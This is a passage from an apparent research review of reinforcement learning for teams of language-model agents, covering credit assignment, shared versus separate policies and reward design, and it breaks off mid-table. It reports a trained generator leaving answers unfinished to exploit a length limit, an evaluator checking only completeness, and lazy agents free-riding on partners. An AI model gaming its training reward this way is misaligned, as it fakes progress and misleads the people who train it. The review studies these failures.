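| Common baseline: advantage of a success | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Common baseline: advantage of a failure | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Common baseline: average advantage | +0.34 | −1.38 |
| Common baseline: average squared advantage | 0.48 | 3.06 |
| Own baseline: advantage of a success | +0.26 | +1.73 |
| Own baseline: advantage of a failure | −3.87 | −0.58 |

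With the common baseline, training pushes three of B's four outputs strongly downwards, although B may have done as well as anyone could on those attempts. This doesn't bias B's update in the long run, because B's output had no influence on whether B was called. But each update uses only a few rollouts, and B's updates are unnecessarily large and noisy.

Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of agent k's gradient grows in proportion to

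$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

apart from a correction that they expect to be small. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group, and μ with subscript k and σ with subscript k cover only the outputs of agent k. For B the factor is 3.06. Dr. MAS brings it to 1 for every agent by using the agent's own statistics:

$$A_k=\frac{R-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

With this remedy, however, if every rollout that includes B fails, B's rewards are all equal and B learns nothing from them, even if the team did better in the rollouts without B.

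The joint reward R is 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for invalid actions. Dr. MAS rescales each agent's update but, unlike counterfactual credit methods, doesn't estimate how much the agent contributed.

### Stability and accuracy

Feng and colleagues trained a solver and a verifier for mathematics, and a team of three for questions that require searching. In the search team, a verifier calls an answer agent if the team has enough information and a search agent if it doesn't. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 attempts per question.

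| Task and model | One agent, GRPO | Shared policy, GRPO | Shared policy, Dr. MAS | Separate policies, GRPO | Separate policies, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

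Dr. MAS had a higher average than ordinary GRPO in all eight comparisons. The reported overall gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search are relative, equal to 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. About three quarters of the search gain comes from the one GRPO run that collapsed to 28.0%. The other search gains were between 1 and 2.4 points, and the tables give no margins of error.

In the collapsed run, the team learned to stop calling the search agent. The size of that agent's gradient rose above 80, and the calculation then broke down. Under Dr. MAS the gradients stayed small. In a test of the method's separate parts on this task, using each agent's own mean alone raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, using its own standard deviation alone raised it to 42.9%, and using both raised it to 43.8%.

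The common baseline can't fully explain the gradient explosion. In any group of N rewards, none lies more than √(N−1) standard deviations from the mean. The search experiments used groups of five, so every advantage had to lie between −2 and 2. A gradient above 80 therefore also requires the model's own gradients to have become very large. Poorly scaled updates may have pushed the weights into an unstable region. That would fit the fact that the remedy worked, but the formula alone doesn't show it.

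Feng and colleagues also compare their mathematics results with AT-GRPO's. With a shared Qwen3-8B policy, Dr. MAS scored 54.8% on AIME 2024 and AT-GRPO scored 50.0%. The experiments differ too much to rank the methods by these scores, since a single agent trained with GRPO scored 36.0% in one paper and 18.3% in the other.

In the sample dialogues, agents use one another's work. In one, they had to name the county where the racing driver Mark Dismore was born. The search agent found the town of Greenfield, Indiana. The verifier noted that the county was still missing, and another search found Hancock County.

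In the mathematics example, the solver had to find the expected number of regions in a disk cut by two perpendicular diameters and 25 random segments, each joining points in different quarters of the edge. It answered 379, using a formula for lines that all cross each other. The verifier objected that the segments don't all cross, and the solver corrected its answer to 204.

The revised reasoning was still wrong. The solver counted 25 expected crossings between segments and diameters and 150 among the segments. The true values are 33⅓ and 141⅔, which happen to have the same sum, so a reward for the final answer doesn't penalize the errors. Because the reward applies to the whole rollout, the solver's first answer of 379 receives the same advantage as its correction.

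## One policy for all roles or one per role: a controlled comparison

AT-GRPO's comparison of shared and separate policies covered only two-agent teams, and the better choice varied with the task. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng et al., 2026) ran a broader test of 36 training runs, using one training method throughout and comparing every team with a model trained alone.

### Three teams and one reward

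In the smallest team, a generator answers a problem, and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with a critique. On mathematics, the generator has up to three attempts. In the voting team, three voters answer independently, and an aggregator reads their answers and gives the final one. In the largest team, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

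Zeng and colleagues trained each team on mathematics and on programming, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each combination ran once with a shared policy and once with separate policies. All the runs trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3 models, so the results may not hold for full fine-tuning or other model families. Even with separate policies, the three voters share an adapter, and so do the three workers.

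The training method is GRPO with the per-agent baseline from Dr. MAS and no KL penalty. The team produces eight rollouts for each problem, and a program checks the final answer. Every role's output in a rollout receives the same team reward. For mathematics, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For programming, it is the share of hidden tests passed. The software cuts off each mathematics output at 5,120 tokens, and this limit had a large effect on what the agents learned.

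### Two baselines from a model trained alone

The first baseline is one answer from a model trained alone with GRPO on the same problems. A team could beat it even without team training, because a team makes several attempts at each problem and checks or combines them. The second baseline therefore uses the model trained alone in every role, which gives it the same structure as the trained team without the team training.

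The table gives each run's accuracy on mathematics, in percent, at its best checkpoint up to training step 300. It also includes the accuracy of a vote among three answers from the model trained alone.

| Team and model size | Alone: one answer | Alone: vote of three | Alone: placed in every role | Team: separate policies | Team: shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator, 0.6B | 31.4 | 36.9 | 32.8 | 39.5 | 29.5 |
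| Generator and evaluator, 1.7B | 49.9 | 57.8 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 50.5 |
| Generator and evaluator, 4B | 66.6 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 75.2 | 65.8 |
| Voting, 0.6B | 31.4 | 36.9 | 32.1 | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| Voting, 1.7B | 49.9 | 57.8 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 |
| Voting, 4B | 66.6 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 68.1 | 59.4 |
| Orchestrator and workers, 0.6B | 31.4 | 36.9 | 37.7 | 36.0 | 31.6 |
| Orchestrator and workers, 1.7B | 49.9 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 52.3 |
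| Orchestrator and workers, 4B | 66.6 | 74.0 | 76.1 | 67.9 | 69.6 |

Only the generator and evaluator with separate policies clearly beat the second baseline on mathematics, and they did so at all three sizes. With 1.7 billion parameters they scored 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for one answer from the model trained alone and 48.4% for that model in both roles. At the same size, the trained orchestrator team beat a single answer by 5.5 points, but the model trained alone did even better in the same roles. Without the second baseline, team training would have looked successful there.

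On programming, the generator and evaluator with separate policies scored 4.0 points above the second baseline at 0.6B and 3.1 above it at 1.7B, but 9.0 below it at 4B. With a shared policy, the pair also scored 1.9 points above that baseline at 0.6B.

Separate policies reached a higher peak than a shared policy in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Zeng and colleagues ran each combination with only one random seed, so a difference of two or three points in any one row could be chance. The consistency across rows is better evidence, though it can't fully replace repeated runs. In *Multi²* (2026), which trained a different hierarchical team for interactive environments, role-specific adapters beat a shared adapter on every benchmark in the comparison, by 6 to 25 points.

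### Learning to leave an answer unfinished

The generator and evaluator succeeded largely through a joint strategy for getting around the length limit. Before training, the 1.7B generator hit the limit on 3% of its first attempts. By the best checkpoint of the run with separate policies, that had risen to 58%. Its finished attempts were correct 89% of the time, compared with about 71% for the finished answers of the model trained alone.

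The evaluator learned to respond mostly to whether an answer was complete, and did little checking of the mathematics. It accepted 95% of correct first attempts and sent back 99% of the wrong ones that the limit had cut off, but only 15% of the wrong ones that the generator had finished.

This gave the generator an incentive to finish an attempt only when it was likely to be right. Of the wrong first attempts, 293 of the 808 that were cut off led to a correct final answer after another try, compared with none of the 67 that were finished. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, an unfinished attempt did not reduce the generator's reward if a retry succeeded.

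Zeng and colleagues then replaced the trained evaluator with a fixed rule that lets the generator continue whenever the limit has cut it off. They also applied the rule to the model trained alone. These tests divide the pair's lead over a single answer into three parts, in percentage points:

| Source of the lead | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying cut-off answers, with the model trained alone | 1.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
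| Using the generator trained in the pair instead | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Using the trained evaluator instead of the fixed rule | 5.2 | −2.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 |

At 1.7B and 4B, the fixed rule reproduced the whole result. At 1.7B, the trained generator scored 60.4% with the rule and 57.6% with the evaluator. At 4B, it scored about 75% with either. Most of the lead came from the retries, which required no team training. The 1.7B generator contributed 4.5 points, which is the clearest sign that it had learned something useful for the pair.

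The 0.6B evaluator often helped by solving the problem itself. In 344 of the 408 cases where a wrong first attempt led to a correct final answer, the evaluator had stated that answer before the generator did. At 4B, this happened in only 34 of 503 cases.

For the larger models, raising the token limit helped about as much as adding a partner. With a limit of 10,240 tokens, the 1.7B model trained alone scored 57.4% and used about 4,000 tokens per problem. The trained pair scored 57.6% and used 7,500. With a limit of 15,360 tokens, the 4B model trained alone scored 76.3%, slightly above the pair.

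Zeng and colleagues did not give the teams and the baselines equal compute, which makes some of the remaining leads hard to interpret. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes crediting a team with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the relevant resources. By that rule, the 0.6B pair's lead of 2.6 points over a vote of three doesn't yet count, because the pair used 14,100 tokens per problem and the vote used 10,500.

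The choice of baseline matters in other studies too. In an audit of nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer made of the most probable tokens. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline sampled answers from the model instead. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents match or beat teams on questions that take several reasoning steps when both use the same number of reasoning tokens.

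### Why a shared policy learns slowly

The way GRPO averages its loss gives short outputs a large influence on a shared policy. The standard version first averages over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t},$$

where N is the number of outputs, T with subscript i is the length of output i, and ℓ is the loss on one token. Suppose an evaluator writes a verdict of 100 tokens and a generator writes a solution of 5,000. Each output has half of the total weight. A token in the verdict therefore has a weight of 1/200 and a token in the solution 1/10,000, a difference of 50 times. If the loss were a plain average over all 5,100 tokens, the verdict would have only 2% of the weight.

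The gradients can be even more unequal than the weights, because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel when averaged. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the average would shrink with the square root of the length. The verdict's gradient would be 1/10 the size of a typical token's and the solution's about 1/71, so the verdict would account for 88% of the two combined. (This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper.)

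Zeng and colleagues measured a similar imbalance in the 1.7B voting team with a shared policy. On mathematics, the aggregator wrote one of every four outputs and averaged 163 tokens per output, compared with 2,241 for the voters. Yet it accounted for 76% to 90% of the summed size of the roles' gradients. On programming, where both roles wrote about 850 tokens per output, its share was 15% to 33%, close to the 25% expected if every output contributed equally.

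The imbalance also exists with separate policies, where the aggregator's share was 78% to 89%. It does little harm there because the aggregator's gradient changes only the aggregator's adapter. The AdamW optimizer also rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so an adapter with small gradients can still learn at a normal speed. In a shared adapter, the aggregator's large gradient mostly determines the direction of the update for every role. The shared adapter changed more per training step than the fastest separate adapter in 17 of 18 comparisons, but much of that change did little for the voters.

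To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues repeated the 1.7B voting run with a shared policy, but multiplied each output's loss by the average output length for its role divided by the overall average. In the example above, this would multiply the verdict's loss by 0.04 and the solution's by 1.96. The reweighted run took 136 steps to reach 90% of the improvement that both it and the ordinary shared run achieved, while the ordinary run took 281. Separate policies took 109 steps in their own comparison with the ordinary run. Reweighting closed 56% of the gap in the voters' own accuracy early in training and 43% at the peaks. So unequal gradients explain roughly half of the voters' disadvantage in this team, though this estimate is based on only one run.

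*DAPO* (2025) had already criticised the averaging rule in single-agent training for giving too little weight to the tokens of long solutions, and had replaced it with an average over all tokens. But according to *Balanced Aggregation* (2026), when right and wrong answers differ in length, averaging over all tokens gives the longer kind more influence.

Another option is to calculate a separate loss for each role and add the losses together. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) did this with a single Qwen3-8B model that both searched for evidence and wrote answers. The model averaged 47.2% on seven sets of questions, compared with 45.6% for the best single-agent baseline. This shows that a shared policy can beat a model trained alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the separate losses, because each role also had its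 own reward.

### Why separate policies declined

Separate policies learned faster but often got worse later. With separate policies, the 1.7B voting team fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300, and the 4B voting team fell from 68.1% at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215. At the last step where Zeng and colleagues tested both arrangements on mathematics, separate policies led in only four of nine comparisons, and all three voting teams with separate policies trailed their counterparts with a shared policy. They found no significant decline with separate policies on programming.

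The voters caused the problem. Between steps 130 and 300, the share of the 1.7B team's voter answers that hit the length limit rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. The share of problems that at least one voter solved fell from 57.1% to 46.3%, so a better aggregator could not have prevented all of the loss. The team's success rate on its training problems also fell, by 15 points, so reward hacking was not the cause.

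The likely cause is the number of updates. Three voters produce three times as many outputs as one aggregator. The training software splits outputs into batches of a fixed size and updates the adapter after each batch, so the voters' adapter received three updates per training step and the aggregator's received one. Zeng and colleagues tested this and other explanations with variations on the 1.7B voting run:

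| Run | Updates per training step | Peak accuracy (step) | Last accuracy (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 3 | 50.9 (190) | 40.7 (300) |
| Separate policies, each voter scored on its own answer | 3 | 56.0 (190) | 47.7 (275) |
| One role, no team | 3 | 50.2 (170) | 42.8 (300) |
| Separate policies, three updates merged into one | 1 | 60.9 (470) | 58.9 (500) |
| Shared policy | 4 | 48.6 (400) | 47.7 (450) |
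| Shared policy, reweighted by length | 4 | 49.2 (190) | 34.7 (300) |

The updates in the table are to the adapter that the voters use. The run with one role declined without an aggregator or a team reward, so teamwork is not necessary for the decline. The ordinary shared policy received even more updates and hardly declined, but most of its gradient came from the aggregator. After reweighting toward the voters' outputs, the shared policy learned faster and then declined by 14.5 points. The decline therefore seems to require many updates that mainly change how the model solves problems.

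In the merged run, the voters' adapter learned from the same number of outputs but received one update per training step. It reached 51.1% at step 190, almost the same as the original run, and then kept improving. Zeng and colleagues conclude only that merging delayed the decline. Their caution is justified because the merged run ended after 500 updates, fewer than the 570 the original run took to peak.

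Given the peak of 60.9%, the voting team's poor results may be due more to the update schedule than to training voters together. That peak came outside the 300-step window of the main comparison, so it can't simply replace the 50.9% in the first table, but the model trained alone peaked at only 53.9% even with 430 steps. For mathematics, the published Dr. MAS software already updates each model once per training step.

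How long a shared policy stays stable is less certain, because several of those runs ended at or soon after their best checkpoint, leaving little time for a decline to appear.

### Rewards for wrong answers in successful teams

The team reward also reinforced many wrong answers. If two voters are right, one is wrong, and the aggregator picks the right answer, all four outputs earn a reward of 1. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over the checkpoints that Zeng and colleagues examined. The last two rows compare the accuracy of each role's own answers with the accuracy of the model trained alone.

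| Measure | Voters | Workers | Generator's first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of rewarded outputs, mathematics | 24.8% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| Wrong share of rewarded outputs, programming | 21.5% | 36.2% | 30.8% |
| Rewarded share of cut-off outputs, mathematics | 17.1% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Rewarded share of cut-off outputs, programming | 2.9% | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy compared with training alone, mathematics | −9.7 points | −11.8 points | −9.2 points |
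| Accuracy compared with training alone, programming | −1.6 points | −3.5 points | −3.4 points |

For the model trained alone, no wrong answer earned a reward. On mathematics, only 0.3% of its cut-off outputs did.

In the 4B orchestrator team with separate policies, the workers became much less accurate while still earning rewards. Their accuracy fell from 56% to 34% between steps 100 and 180. The team's accuracy fell by only about eight points, to 60%, because the synthesizer increasingly solved problems that no worker had solved. By step 180 it did so on 15.6% of problems, and 42% of the workers' wrong outputs earned a reward.

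Some of those rewards may have been deserved, because an unfinished derivation can give the synthesizer most of what it needs. But the team reward is the same whether the partial work helped or the synthesizer started from scratch.

A more direct reward worked better for voters, which supply answers. When Zeng and colleagues scored each voter on its own answer and only the aggregator on the final one, the 1.7B team's peak rose from 50.9% to 56.0%. The voters' adapter still received three updates per training step, and the later decline remained.

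## Rewards for individual contribution within a team

Zeng and colleagues could score each voter separately because every voter gives an answer. A planner or critic may never give an answer, so a reward for its contribution has to measure what it adds to other agents' work. Several groups have built such rewards, mainly because one agent can end up doing nearly all the work when every agent gets the same reward.

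### Lazy agents

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) reports this problem in ReMA, an earlier framework for mathematics. A meta-thinking agent that plans the solution takes turns with a reasoning agent that carries out the steps. Both agents use the same policy with different prompts. Every turn in a rollout gets the same advantage, which depends only on the final answer.

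After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or repeated what its partner had written. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything the agent wrote in one turn and recorded how much the predictions for the next turn changed. A small change means the partner would have continued in much the same way without that turn. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt that discouraged trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6% and narrowed the gap in influence.

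The measure doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A wrong calculation that misleads the partner counts as a large contribution.

Zhang and colleagues blame the way ReMA averages over turns. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in a rollout with two turns and 1/4 in a rollout with four, so a lazy reply that leads to a shorter success is reinforced more strongly. They also say that short failures are penalised less than long ones, but the same weights penalise each turn of a short failure more. Because GRPO's advantages average zero, the two effects cancel out if short and long dialogues succeed equally often. So the averaging can magnify a difference in success rates but can't favour short dialogues by itself. Giving both agents the same reward may be a more basic cause. Once the meta-thinking agent solves most problems alone, the reasoning agent's turns barely affect the score, and training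 does nothing to maintain their quality.

Their own method, Dr. MAMR, drops the averaging over turns and adds two terms to the advantage of each step:

$$A_{\text{step}}=A+\alpha\,C+\beta\,S.$$

A is the usual advantage from the final answer, and C measures the step's influence. To calculate C, Zhang and colleagues compare the probability of the next step with and without the current one in the history, then average over similar steps in other rollouts. The printed formula has the opposite sign, probably a misprint, which would penalise influence if α is positive. S applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier output and starts again. A restart earns +1 if it makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse.

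The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | One agent, GRPO | Untrained pair | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues tested each part of the method with the 7B model on four of the benchmarks. The full method averaged 50.0%, compared with 45.0% when they kept the averaging over turns, 43.6% without the influence term and 47.2% without restarts. A single agent trained with GRPO averaged 46.2% on the same four. Two of these benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so the exact differences are uncertain. ReMA is a weak baseline because its training reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps.

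The influence term rewards an agent for changing what its partner does next, but only the advantage from the final answer depends on whether the change is an improvement.

### The team's score without one agent

Counterfactual credit tries to measure usefulness instead. An agent receives the team's reward minus an estimate of what the team would have earned without it:

$$\Delta_i=R_{\text{team}}-R_{\text{without }i}.$$

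Suppose agent A drafts a solution, and agent B checks it and gives the final answer. Without B, the draft would be the final answer.

| A's draft | Final answer | Team reward | Reward without B | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B can't affect a draft that A has already written, so subtracting the draft's score from B's reward, as MADA-RL's formula for critics does, leaves B's average update unchanged. B therefore has the same incentive to help as under an equal reward.

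Counterfactual credit is less noisy than a team reward. With a team reward, it takes about 200 rollouts of each kind to detect that B's checking raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, as calculated earlier. With counterfactual credit, an idle B always earns 0, and a careful B that only corrects wrong drafts earns 1 in 10% of rollouts, so about 36 rollouts are enough.

Crediting the agent that writes first is harder, because removing its output means running the rest of the team again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers this case, using teams in which a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. For each question, the algorithm (CCPO) samples four team rollouts and four answers that the Solver writes without the Thinker. It pairs each team rollout with a solo answer and subtracts the solo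 score from the team score. It then squeezes the difference into the range −1 to 1 and computes a group-relative advantage for the Thinker.

The Solver's reward is a weighted average of the team score and the solo score. The team score gets more weight if the Thinker has usually helped. In practice, the two weights stay nearly equal because the Thinker's average contribution is small compared with its variation.

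Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, and that it can reduce noise compared with a reward that has no baseline. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average, and each solo answer adds its own noise. Suppose all four team answers are right, and the solo answers are right, wrong, right and wrong. Ordinary GRPO would make no update. CCPO gives the Thinker's four outputs advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1, although the solo answers don't depend on the outputs they are paired with. Averaging the four solo scores first would remove this noise, but GRPO would then cancel the subtraction.

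Li and colleagues trained on 7,500 MATH problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, in percent.

| Model | Untrained pair | Equal reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B base | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 |

All four gains over the equal reward are smaller than the standard error of the difference, if the scores are treated as independent. On the other benchmarks, CCPO did better in 9 of 14 comparisons. When Li and colleagues replaced GRPO with GSPO, CCPO lowered Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH500 from 87.0% to 84.4%. These are single runs, and CCPO used more compute than the equal reward.

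To check for free-riding, Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three trained teams. Accuracy fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points, so the Thinkers were contributing something. Li and colleagues don't report the same test for teams trained on an equal reward, so the result doesn't show that CCPO reduced free-riding.

They also tried SEPO, a method that needs less computation, in which each agent rates its own contribution and its partner's. The agents receive +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings adjust each agent's reward by at most 0.2. After a right answer, a larger share of the credit for one agent means a smaller share for the other, so they have a small reason to compete that they wouldn't have with equal rewards.

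Counterfactual credits don't have to add up to the team's reward. Suppose A alone would succeed 40% of the time, B alone 50%, and the two together 70%. A's counterfactual credit is 0.2 and B's is 0.3, which total 0.5 rather than 0.7. Shapley credit, an idea from game theory, averages what an agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it gets 0.3. B gets 0.4, and the total is 0.7. But half the weight in A's credit is now on how well A does alone, which weakens A's incentive to help B.

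The computation needed for Shapley credit grows quickly with team size because it requires a score for every possible subset of the team. A team of two has 4 subsets, counting the empty one, and a team of nine has 512. Removing one agent at a time from a team of nine requires only ten scores. With language models, each score can require several long rollouts. Among the 84 works that Zhang catalogued up to May 2026, only one explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for individual messages.

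### When an equal reward is enough

If counterfactual credit mainly removes noise, an equal reward should also work with enough data. Results from video games support this. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle, and all the agents receive the same team reward. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained the agents with independent PPO, in which each agent estimates the value of its own situation without a joint estimate for the team. These agents matched or beat the leading methods that learned a joint value. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO, with minimal tuning, was competitive with more specialised methods on four sets of cooperative tasks, including Google Research Football and the card game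 Hanabi.

When all agents receive the same reward, each gets the full benefit of helping a partner and gains nothing by being lazy unless effort is penalized. Free-riding is then mostly a failure to learn, which more data can correct. Dr. MAS and the Avalon-M1 training by Zarov and colleagues both keep an equal reward.

Learning from a team reward is easier in StarCraft. The team usually receives rewards throughout the battle, as its units damage their opponents, and simulating millions of moves takes little compute. A team of language models may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score.

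### Rewards for useful facts and questions

Artificial tasks can provide much more frequent feedback. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* presents a method called CoSIR, in which teams of two to four agents choose among four options. Each option has a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, so the agents have to exchange them. All the agents share one policy.

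A program keeps track of the ratings that each agent has seen or heard, written K with subscript i. From these it calculates the probability P that each option is the best one. If y* is the option that really is best, the team's surprisal is

$$\Phi=-\sum_i \log_2 P(y^*\mid K_i).$$

An agent earns a reward for sharing a rating if this lowers its teammates' surprisal. For example, if a rating raises the probability of the best option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, each listener's surprisal falls by one bit, for a total of two. The program multiplies the total by 0.7, because listeners miss 30% of ordinary messages, and subtracts 0.01 for the time it takes to read a statement, so the speaker earns 1.39. If both listeners already knew the rating, the speaker would lose 0.01.

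A statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker has evidence for it, so a lucky guess earns nothing. An invented rating incurs an extra penalty of 0.04. When a message contains several ratings, the program divides the reward among them, sometimes using the Shapley formula. The formula is practical here because each value requires a quick calculation instead of a new rollout.

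When an agent asks a teammate a question, it earns a reward based on how much a truthful answer would reduce surprisal for everyone except that teammate. The program caps this reduction at two bits and multiplies it by the probability that the teammate will speak again. The agent receives the reward as soon as it asks, even if the teammate never answers. An agent loses 0.10 for asking for a rating it already has or for leaving a teammate's question unanswered.

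Agents also give private answers, which earn

$$r_{\text{answer}}=P(\text{chosen option}\mid K_i)+\text{share of totals calculated correctly}.$$

This reward depends on the evidence an agent has, not on the true answer. An agent that picks an option that has a probability of 0.6 and adds up all four totals correctly earns 1.6, even if ratings it hasn't seen make another option better. The agent therefore has no reason to guess against its evidence.

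The reward for sharing depends only on what teammates gain, measured by how much an ideal reader would learn from the message. The team's final decision doesn't affect it. A speaker therefore earns the same amount even if its teammate ignores the fact, but the teammate loses some of its own reward for giving a poor private answer.

The researchers then tested the models on seven collaboration tasks outside the training environment. They compared CoSIR with a version trained in the same environment on the team's final result alone. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks, in percent.

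| Model | Before training | Final team result | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR also improved the average on every task for all three models. Its advantage over the team reward is 3.0 to 3.6 points, which reflects the amount of feedback as well as the kind. At each turn, CoSIR writes 16 candidate messages and scores them all, while the team-reward version learns only from the discussion that took place.

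Training changed the discussions in the intended direction, though unevenly. On HiddenBench, where each agent holds private facts that bear on a group decision, Qwen3-8B agents shared 74.3% of those facts after training, up from 68.5%. In one task, a team had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies, and one agent knew that the backup generator at a popular site had failed. The untrained agent never mentioned this and the team chose wrongly, but after training the agent mentioned it in the first round and the team chose correctly. Across three tasks and all three models, another language model judged that agents ignored teammates' input in 22.8% of conversations after training, down from 26.3%, but found no drop in how often they withheld information.

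### Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

Two companies that train large models for public use have made different choices about which agents to reward. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi team trained an orchestrator that creates subagents and divides the work among them. The subagents run on fixed earlier checkpoints of the model, and the team treated their results as information from the environment during training, so it didn't have to work out how much credit each subagent deserved.

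The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the creation of subagents, because an orchestrator can otherwise end up doing everything itself. That reward alone could encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards completed subtasks. The last term scores the result. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only the last term.

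The Kimi team also limits the number of steps on the slowest path through the work. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the path has 31 steps. Dividing the same 52 subagent steps into 17, 17 and 18 shortens it to 19. On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its F1 score, which combines completeness and precision, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

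This arrangement gives the orchestrator a strong incentive to give the subagents clear instructions and sensible subtasks, because its reward depends on their work. The subagents' weights don't change, so they can't learn to free-ride or to write more useful reports. *From Delegation to Coordination* (November 2026) instead trains the main agent and its subagents together, using a method called LEAD-RL. It keeps the correctness of the final answer as the only team reward and uses a scoring rubric to correct how much credit the subagents inherit. Answer quality improved across five benchmarks and two model families, so freezing the subagents isn't the only way to deal with ambiguous credit.

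DeepSeek trained the team mode of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) with a reward for collaboration itself. In this mode, a lead agent creates teammates that share its files and can message one another. The training reward combines task performance with a bonus for delegation and communication, minus a penalty for the time along the slowest path. The bonus encourages an agent to contact its partners whether or not the contact helps them, so the task reward and time penalty have to discourage pointless messages. In describing the reward, DeepSeek gives no weights and doesn't mention gradually removing the bonus. It also doesn't explain how the lead and its teammates divide the reward, so each teammate's incentive is unclear.

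In DeepSeek's preliminary results, teams outperformed single agents at every time limit tested. On 172 programming tasks from ProgramBench, teams produced a nearly complete solution in 30.0% of attempts within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for single agents. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder set of software tasks, teams scored 32.9% within 20 hours, compared with 28.2% for single agents. But a team can do more work in the same time by using more compute, and DeepSeek selected the strongest team configurations it had observed. It also didn't train a team without the bonus, so the bonus may have contributed little.

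*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares teams of ten DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents with equal numbers of independent agents under the same time limit, counting the best result from each group. Teams did better on three of eight tasks and tied on three. Independent agents did slightly better on one, a mathematical formalisation task, and reached the maximum score sooner on another, a browser exploitation task.

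## How directly the rewards pay for cooperation with copies

These methods all reward effects on a score, and their formulas would be the same if the partner were a different model, so none of them rewards an agent specifically for helping a copy. They differ in how much they reward an agent for helping its partner succeed. In the table, a partner's result is its own score, or the team's score if the team has only one. The AT-GRPO row follows the method's published pseudocode.

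| Agent | Does a partner's result enter its reward? | Can it change that result? | Does the partner run on the same weights? | Can it gain by giving up some of its own score to help? | Does training treat copies differently from other partners? |
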